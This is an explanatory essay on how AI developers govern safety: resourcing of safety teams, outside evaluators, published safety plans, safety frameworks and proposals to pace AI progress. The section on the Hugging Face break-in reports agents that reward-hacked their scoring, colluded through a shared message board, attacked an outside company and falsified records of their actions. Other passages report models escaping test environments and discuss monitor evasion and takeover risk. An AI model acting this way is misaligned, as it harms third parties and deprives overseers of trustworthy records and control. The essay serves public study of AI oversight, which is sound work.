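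Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, has argued for applying this approach to AI and suggested a specification of about 300 pages. Developers already do something similar when they write long documents on how a model should respond to requests for, say, medical advice or help with a biological weapon. They add to these documents as models become more capable.

Critics reply that nobody can complete even the first step for a superintelligence, because nobody can say in advance what it must do, as a designer can for a bridge. Nobody in 1994 could have told Jeff Bezos how to build Amazon's cloud-computing business, because he and his staff had not yet invented it. An AI that could found and run such companies would be valuable because its owners wouldn't have to tell it what to do.

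A developer could write a much shorter specification that lists only what the AI must never do, such as break the law, but engineers don't know how to guarantee such a rule by design either. They could instead aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, for example by making a model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. This would be useful, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves in conditions unlike the tests, where it may fail right away.

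The critics don't reject the method, but they think a specification for a superintelligence would have to describe its motives rather than its actions, and that researchers don't yet understand AI motives well enough to write one. In the meantime, developers can use the method on the parts of their work they do understand, such as the computers on which they test their agents.

High-reliability engineering has much in common with Yudkowsky's alignment mindset, such as writing down assumptions and searching for unforeseen flaws. But engineers can learn it from other engineers, and they don't rely on the builder to judge the result. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates airliner crashes, and it is independent of both the airline and the manufacturer.

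All of this costs time and money, so somebody at the company must have the power to insist on it.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case of talented safety researchers without that power. Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike, had co-founded OpenAI and sat on its board. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years.

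The team never got anything close to that, according to six people familiar with its work cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Its share came out of a budget that managers revised every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for more. The team published its experiments on having a weak model supervise a stronger one, but a lack of chips held up its more ambitious ideas.

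The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Tech Brew cites a New Yorker report that the team got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That is at most a tenth of what the first interpretation required and 20–40% of what the second did. Under the third, OpenAI was on schedule and would have owed the team another 14–17% in the fourth year, but the team did not last that long.

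In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work there. Kahn's sources said he had been the only member of the team with enough political capital to win arguments about computing power. Sutskever and Leike, the team's leaders, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. OpenAI then disbanded the team, ten months into its four-year plan, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

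Yudkowsky had written that the technical lead needs "effectively unlimited political capital", and the team's fate supports that claim. Even Sutskever's position may not have been enough, since one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of chips began in the team's first months, when Sutskever was still at the height of his influence. But the remedy doesn't require a genius. OpenAI could have stated the promise as a number of chips per quarter and given control of the budget to someone whom product managers could not overrule.

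A lack of talent was probably not the main problem, since Leike has taken the same plan much further at Anthropic. But he has had far more capable models there, so the comparison doesn't show how much the team would have achieved at OpenAI with its full 20%.

The account of the shortage comes mostly from anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and agreed that safety work had to improve with each new model. They favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones, and wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities".

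### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division, but many later left. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had listed eight further departures, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman.

The reorganisations continued in February 2026, when OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, whose task was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). In July its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). The Financial Times then wrote that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness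 team* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for merging safety and research teams. Safety staff who work beside the people training a model learn about problems sooner and can change the training itself, which a separate team may be unable to do. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered this possibility after the 2024 merger, but also thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. If one manager answers for both a model's safety and its progress, the board may never hear about a conflict between the two.

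Organisation charts are therefore weak evidence. It would be more useful to know how much computing power the safety staff control and whether they can stop a release. In August 2026, soon after the July changes, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So somebody at the company could still delay an important product, but we can't tell from the decision whether that was the safety staff or Altman.

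### The break-in at Hugging Face

A month earlier, OpenAI's own agents had shown that its internal security was weak. The company had given tens of thousands of AI agents hacking exercises and believed it was keeping each agent separate from the others. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat and found a shared system where they could leave each other messages.

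About 1,200 agents used this message board in the week of 7–13 July, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the exercises were scored so they could trick the scoring program. The agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but more than 90% of those active on the board once it was under way quickly joined, partly out of a general inclination to help other agents.

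The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained false entries, all of them small tests. The agents nearly always meant to fool the scoring program rather than people, which is somewhat reassuring about their motives. But the same methods could hide much worse behaviour from the people who depend on those records.

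Yudkowsky's security condition would not have been enough here, because it concerns thieves outside the project and the danger came from AI systems that OpenAI itself was running. But a project that followed his advice on assumptions, or an ordinary high-reliability engineer, would have written down that safety depended on the agents being unable to communicate, and would have continually checked that this was still true. OpenAI's agents had been using similar message boards in training since May, according to a company presentation that Greenblatt (2026) describes in a summary of the investigation.

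Human monitors alone could not have kept up. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One person spending ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them.

Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also escaped from test environments, according to Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

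### Letting outsiders in

OpenAI was not obliged to let anyone investigate, but it gave the three researchers more than a thousand full transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They worked at its offices for a total of six days and took no payment. Wijk and colleagues call the arrangement an excellent precedent.

It also had strict limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important, and they reported that it had not, except where noted. The agreement covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went or whether the company's planned remedies were any good, which are the questions a regulator would most want answered. Some readers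 criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that air crash investigators have.

According to The Decoder, METR says a fuller investigation would establish whether the agents tried to deceive people and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. It would also involve looking for the cause in particular training runs and checking whether the developer's remedies would remove it. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months.

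That autumn both companies made outside access more permanent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for publication delays.

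The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because a bank must by law answer its examiners and cannot dismiss them, whereas an AI developer can end a voluntary agreement or decline to renew it. Redaction can also remove the most important parts, as it did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research.

Embedded evaluators still provide the check that Yudkowsky left out of his list. Every extra person with access could leak what they learn, but a developer can reduce that risk by screening evaluators as carefully as its own staff. Six more people also add little risk at a company that already employs thousands.

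### What employees say about their leaders

Outsiders can examine transcripts and computers, but it is harder for them to judge whether a company's leaders are trustworthy. Employees know more about this. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned publicly after three years of working on training AI models, mostly at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

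Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI staff had not really absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic staff understood the stakes well but were racing to be first because they believed no competitor would be as careful. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under so much pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

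Coxon is a credible witness about the pressure, and he gave up equity by leaving Anthropic. He told Axios that he resigned two months before he would have owned any shares in the company, though he still has shares in OpenAI (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He warned instead that a company in a race would eventually have to cut corners.

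Two senior colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its research teams, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. These are personal judgements, but both men know the company's alignment work first-hand. If Hubinger is right, Anthropic does not meet Yudkowsky's alignment condition, even if its staff understand the danger well.

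Many people besides these three share the worry. Nolan reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

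Anonymous sources can't show what share of the staff feels this way, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter. Still, a board should take such evidence seriously, because the same people would have to warn it of a dangerous model.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately replied to Huamani about Coxon's resignation, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. In November an OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and pointed to a recent delay in training.

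Anthropic's spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The July incident supports this, since an unreleased model did most of the damage. In August Anthropic described another unreleased model, "Model 2", that its employees used heavily for coding and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A hidden flaw in a model like this could affect the code and data used to build its successors even if no customer ever used it, so rules that apply only before a public release would come too late.

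### Should senior safety staff work inside or outside developers?

Because the field has so few senior people, where they work matters a great deal. The main argument for joining a developer is that only its staff can change how it trains its best models, build safeguards into its products or see a problem months before the public does. Hubinger and Marks also showed that employees can openly criticise their company's position and keep their jobs, at least at Anthropic.

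Safety researchers inside an AI company may achieve little without authority. The Superalignment team worked at the leading AI company of the time, on a problem the company had called vital, and could not get the chips it needed. Someone considering a senior safety job could negotiate for a fixed computing budget, a direct line to the board and a written right to delay a release before accepting. Candidates with good offers elsewhere have the most bargaining power, and they lose much of it once they sign.

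They should also read the terms for leaving. In 2024, OpenAI's departing employees had to accept an agreement that allowed the company to take back shares they already owned if they criticised it. Kahn reported that Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company would change it. Even without such a clause, an employee whose wealth is mostly in company shares has a reason to stay quiet.

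People outside the developers can speak freely but usually know less. The Hugging Face investigation shows how much a few of them can do when a company gives them access. In six days of work, they produced a detailed public account of the agents' behaviour, which people trust more because OpenAI did not pay for it. METR is small, so placing six people at a single company is a large commitment, and each additional senior evaluator makes a noticeable difference.

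Governments can require developers to do things that non-profits can only request. Britain's AI Security Institute can also test and compare models from competing companies more impartially than any developer can. A senior researcher there may have less computing power and lower pay, but can help write rules that apply to every company, including those that would never hire a strong critic. Binding rules are probably the best answer to the belief that someone less responsible will win the race, because they restrain that competitor too. But they depend on a government that is willing to act, and an expert whose advice ministers ignore is no better off than Leike was at OpenAI.

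Where senior staff should work therefore depends on the job as well as the employer. Research that changes how a model is trained has to happen largely inside a developer, so a senior person who can secure a real budget for it should probably go there. Whoever judges whether the result is safe enough must be able to give an unwelcome answer without asking the company's permission, so senior staff who are good at that work will usually do more good outside. However, developers can currently pay them far more.

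## What would a strategy made in advance contain?

Safety staff who can delay a model still need to know when to do so, and a developer with a strategy has decided this in advance. Many published plans consist mostly of research topics, such as interpretability or better oversight. A manager can't use a list of topics to decide what to do when the research falls short and the next training run is ready to start.

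The organisers of a large drug trial also have to plan without knowing whether the drug works. Before the first patient takes it, they write down what they want to find out, what results they will accept as proof, what results would make them stop early, and how they would then treat the patients. An independent committee reviews the data during the trial and can recommend ending it.

A strategy for building a superintelligence would have much the same elements:

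- A goal, stated precisely enough that people can tell whether they have reached it.
- Triggers, meaning conditions that oblige the developer to act, such as a model's score on a test.
- The evidence of safety that the developer must have before it proceeds.
- A fallback in case that evidence never arrives.
- A named person or body with the authority to stop the work.

### MIRI's plan of 2017

In 2017 MIRI's researchers started from the outcome they wanted and asked what would most likely have led to it. They repeated the question until they reached something that people could do at once. Bensinger quoted the result in the discussion below Yudkowsky's document on operational adequacy. It has eight steps:

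1. Humanity eventually works out what a very good long-run future would be and brings it about.
2. To avoid deciding in haste, it first needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and solve the full alignment problem.
3. Before that, somebody has to end the acute danger, the years in which any new AGI might destroy humanity.
4. Ending the danger requires some powerful new technology.
5. The likeliest way to get it soon enough is to have early AGI systems carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks.
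6. Those systems must be aligned and have only the abilities the tasks require, because MIRI expected every extra ability to make alignment harder.
7. A project that meets Yudkowsky's conditions must build them. It needs a long enough lead to spend time on safety, and a good understanding of how the system solves problems.
8. Leading researchers must therefore steer towards designs that people can understand. MIRI expected most other designs to need years of extra work before anyone could align them.

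MIRI aimed its research at the last step. The industry instead built large neural networks that even their makers only partly understand. MIRI's plan gave no guidance for that case, because it described only the route to success that MIRI considered most likely.

Working backwards makes a plan easy to criticise, since a reader can see which step is doubtful. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, questioned the sixth step. She thought a limited task might be harder to align than an AI that works out what people want, because avoiding "undesirable side effects" involves a great deal of hidden complexity. Yudkowsky replied that human values would be much harder to train into a dangerously intelligent system using data from safe ones. Both agreed that a plan was needed, but they disagreed about what the first system should be built to do.

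### Four plans from 2024 and 2025

Later authors took neural networks as given and asked how to make them safe. In September 2024, Sam Bowman, who led safety research at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, his personal view of what the company had to get right. He divided the work into three periods based on what AI could do in each.

In the first stage, AI cannot yet transform the world. Anthropic has to solve most of the alignment problem for the first systems that can, protect its models from theft and develop convincing tests for dangerous abilities. In the second stage, AI does much of the remaining safety research while people can still roughly follow its work. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman. Bowman expected that by then the company would have made its most important decisions and would have little chance of recovering from a serious mistake.

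The deadline for each task therefore depends on how fast the technology advances. But Bowman also thought that staying close to the most capable models was perhaps Anthropic's top priority in the first period, within the limits of its safety policy. That part of the plan adds to the race. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company accelerates the field, though it can also pull others towards better practices.

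Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025) what developers would do if they had only about two years. He thought an AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. At a minimum, he wrote, developers must be able to keep their models from being stolen, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be scheming.

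The first layer of Hobbhahn's plan requires little new science. Developers would keep models' written reasoning readable, monitor what models do, limit the harm a misaligned model could cause, and study scheming. The second layer, which might not be ready in time, includes better alignment methods, interpretability and a stronger safety culture. He offered the plan mainly to get others to publish better ones.

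Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, is much longer and more technical. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment. To guard against a misaligned model, it proposes that researchers try to train the model well and also build security around it that should limit the damage if the training fails. Because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the company prefers measures it could quickly add to its current training methods. The paper covers AI up to about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults, and leaves systems far beyond that for later and most governance questions to others.

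In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes different plans depending on how much people are willing to do, and roughly estimates the chance that AI takes over in each case.

| Plan | What people are willing to do | Time for safety work | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries make a strong agreement to slow down | About 10 years | 7% |
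| B | The US government makes its companies' lead a top priority | 1–3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading developer spends much of its lead on safety | 2–9 months | 20% |
| D | 10–30 worried employees get about 3% of the computing power | Very little | 45% |

Greenblatt puts the risk at 75% if hardly anyone at the leading company tries. The estimates are personal judgements. Cases C and D have the same technology and no help from governments, but by his figures, a company that is willing to use a few months' lead for safety cuts the risk by more than half.

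The plans differ most in how they treat failure and who may call a halt.

| Plan | Goal | Triggers | Evidence | Fallback | Who can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Limited AGI that ends the acute danger | None | Full account of how the system works | None | Project's leaders |
| Bowman | Main problems solved before AI is broadly superhuman | Levels of capability | Tests and safety arguments | Company's safety policy | Anthropic |
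| Hobbhahn | No theft, and no scheming by the first AI that speeds up alignment | AI that can replace a top researcher | Tests for scheming | Limit what a misaligned model can do | Not settled |
| Google DeepMind | No severe harm from misuse or misalignment | Tests for dangerous abilities | Structured argument for safety | Security around the model | Not settled |
| Greenblatt | Lowest takeover risk that conditions allow | Changes in political will or lead | Depends on the plan | Next plan down | Governments, a company or nobody |

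The last column is partly unfair, because a research paper can't appoint anybody. But developers have also published their own policies, which can make appointments.

### Safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework is a set of if-then commitments. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. It tests new models for that ability, ideally with enough margin to get a warning before a model has it. If a model does have it, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before training it further.

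Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The policies are better than most of the written plans at naming triggers. Anthropic's first version also had a clear fallback, a promise to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than the company could make them safe.

All three companies have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic had promised to test its models at least every three months, but finished one round three days late and in October 2024 lengthened the interval to six months. It made a bigger change in its third version, of February 2026, when it dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what its competitors did. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and relied more on published goals and regular risk reports.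 Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping while others carried on would help nobody.

OpenAI's first framework graded four kinds of risk, including persuasion, on a four-level scale. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion and kept only the two highest levels. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise much. Google DeepMind mostly expanded its framework, adding deceptive models in February 2025 and harmful manipulation that September.

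The revisions are defensible, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, and a rule written before anyone has tested a dangerous model will probably contain mistakes. But a threshold is supposed to bind a company most when a competitor is close behind. If the company may relax the threshold then, it is a poor guide to what the company will do.

### What happened when the promises cost something

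In May 2025 Anthropic followed a safety policy it had set in advance, but only after making the policy easier to meet. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, as the policy required. Eight days earlier, it had changed the policy so that its security no longer had to stop a sophisticated insider from stealing the model.

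Google failed to keep a promise that was much easier to keep. In 2024, it and other companies pledged to be open about the safety of new models, but in March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing a safety document. Google called the early release experimental.

More recent decisions have required larger sacrifices. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, having already slowed its Astra release, paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost". In November, Anthropic, which had earlier dropped its promise to pause, postponed the training of its next model.

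These decisions show that a leading developer can slow down, but they are weaker evidence that frameworks work. Amodei explained the November delay by saying the company had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models. Outsiders could not have predicted the delay from a published threshold, and can't predict the next one either.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

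Amodei (2026) first argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies had to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In the second essay, on 30 November, he proposed that the law should require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. He proposed that the law should also pace progress at the frontier and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

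He also announced two measures Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. The company moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

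The second measure is a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. Each new model has to sit idle before it can contribute. Amodei thinks a system might soon be able to build its successor without people understanding how, and that no company should allow this. He recommends a wait of 60–90 days for the whole industry, but Anthropic chose 14 days for itself as an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

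Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he belongs to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model separately. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

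| Measure | What it postpones | Median or central estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
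| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The training delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever the company's researchers and their AI tools have discovered since November. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new generation, and the delays add up. But it doesn't stop research either, since the company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

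The estimates are uncertain, and they are not independent because they all come from the same model. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

Gould and Bostock compare their result with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide. A 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that rate, developers would have to leave every new model idle for about 174 days to delay superintelligence by a year. The true figure is probably higher, because the delay gained per day of waiting falls as the wait gets longer, from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day wait.

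Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver speeding through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's proposal was like slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he thought 85 would have been a better figure than 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, even if no research happened during them.

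The training delay achieves more than the 2–3 days, though. Amodei's main reason for it was to improve the alignment of the next model and the security around it. If Anthropic's staff use the six weeks well, that model will be safer and harder to steal, regardless of when superintelligence arrives. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may matter more than the delay. Six weeks is also a real sacrifice, because by Amodei's account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

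The waiting period has an unusually clear trigger, and an evaluator inside the company could easily check whether staff obey it. Its weakness is that it ends after fourteen days, even if nobody has shown that the model is safe to use.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI proposed limits on AI capability that developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards at each threshold. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested basing the limits on how well a model predicts text, and Altman and Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could raise this limit as safety methods and human abilities improved.

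Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by text it hasn't seen. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. If it gave probability *pᵢ* to the *i*th token that actually came, then over *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) ÷ *N*

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Its log-perplexity, which researchers also call "loss", is about 0.69. Better models have lower loss. Researchers measure loss after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and behave like an assistant.

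Pachocki chose this measure because loss has kept falling as models became more capable, whereas many ordinary tests have become too easy for them. He expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's models reach about 0.68–0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers promise not to cross a limit until they can do something specific. For example, they might first have to find a replacement for monitoring models by reading their written reasoning, a method he expects to work less and less well.

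Unlike most of the written plans, this has a numerical trigger and an accompanying requirement for evidence. But Constantin notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one did not.

Davidmanheim objects that the companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, so the second model looks much closer to the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily test all the companies on the same texts. It could make the results comparable by measuring loss per character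 instead of per token.

### Kaplan's criticism

A harder problem is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. His best evidence is a set of figures on OpenAI's models, which Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

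| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

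A limit could also change how companies train. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises Anthropic's worry that developers would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Hubinger fears reinforcement learning on long, real-world tasks more than any other kind of training. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods and apply them as soon as the limit rose.

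Larsen and colleagues share that last worry and add that a company could game the measure. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite even if it is extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones would be harder to tell from honest changes in method.

They still think the proposal would help, because even a temporary delay gives safety work more serial time, and companies could improve a weak standard once they had one. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, roughly estimates how much time. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity improved about half as fast as the capability of the best models (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a year's progress would take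 at least 16 months under a limit, and perhaps nearly three years. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially since a limit would push companies to work harder on improvements the limit doesn't cover.

Kaplan also wants companies to coordinate. Faisal reports that he would replace the single number with three measures: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. Three measures are harder to game than one, but a company could spend longer disputing what the combined results mean. The measure of evasion is the most useful for safety because it directly tests whether people are losing the ability to see what a model is doing.

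### The case against planning in detail

Some people think detailed plans are a waste of time because the technology changes too fast. The plans are good evidence for this view. MIRI's plan depended on a design choice that the industry never made. Hobbhahn wanted developers to rely on models' readable reasoning, and less than two years later Pachocki was looking for a replacement. Perplexity seemed a natural measure of progress until reinforcement learning produced large gains that perplexity doesn't reflect. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says more generally that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

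An outdated plan can do harm. A company may spend years on safeguards against the wrong danger, or follow a rule that no longer protects anyone. If it breaks that rule, even for good reasons, people will take its next promise less seriously.

These are strong arguments against choosing an alignment method years ahead, but much weaker ones against deciding in advance who can stop a training run, because that decision doesn't depend on the training method. Similarly, the drug trial's organisers can choose the committee and agree on when it will meet without knowing what their data will look like.

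Triggers are harder to fix because the tests behind them also go out of date. A developer can partly avoid this by basing a trigger on what people can still do. For example, it might promise to stop if its monitors miss more than a set share of the sabotage a test team hid in an AI's work. The team would have to keep inventing new sabotage, but the promise would still make sense after the next change in training methods. The developer can also decide in advance what to do if a test no longer gives a clear answer. Anthropic did this well with Claude Opus 4, when it applied stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out a danger.

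Authority can fail under pressure, though it doesn't go out of date in the same way. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days. Amodei now proposes that governments should be able to block a dangerous model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company. Lifland agrees, but expects many disputed judgements because the science of measuring these risks is so immature. His group would rather limit how much computing power companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than danger. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

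Without waiting for a government, a company can take the simpler step of keeping the right to change its rules but announcing any relaxation several months before it takes effect, and letting its outside evaluators publish their opinion in the meantime. Managers could still correct a rule that new research had shown to be mistaken, but they could not relax a security standard eight days before releasing the model that had to meet it.

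## What if no team can be ready in time?

A few weeks' delay is enough only for a developer that is already nearly ready. In 2012, MIRI wanted to recruit a team to build an aligned superintelligence. It now thinks no team can be ready on anything like the present schedule, and it spends most of its effort trying to persuade governments to stop the race.

### How MIRI turned from research to advocacy

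MIRI has changed course several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a new, engineering-heavy research programme, but by December 2020 Soares was writing that the programme had "largely failed".

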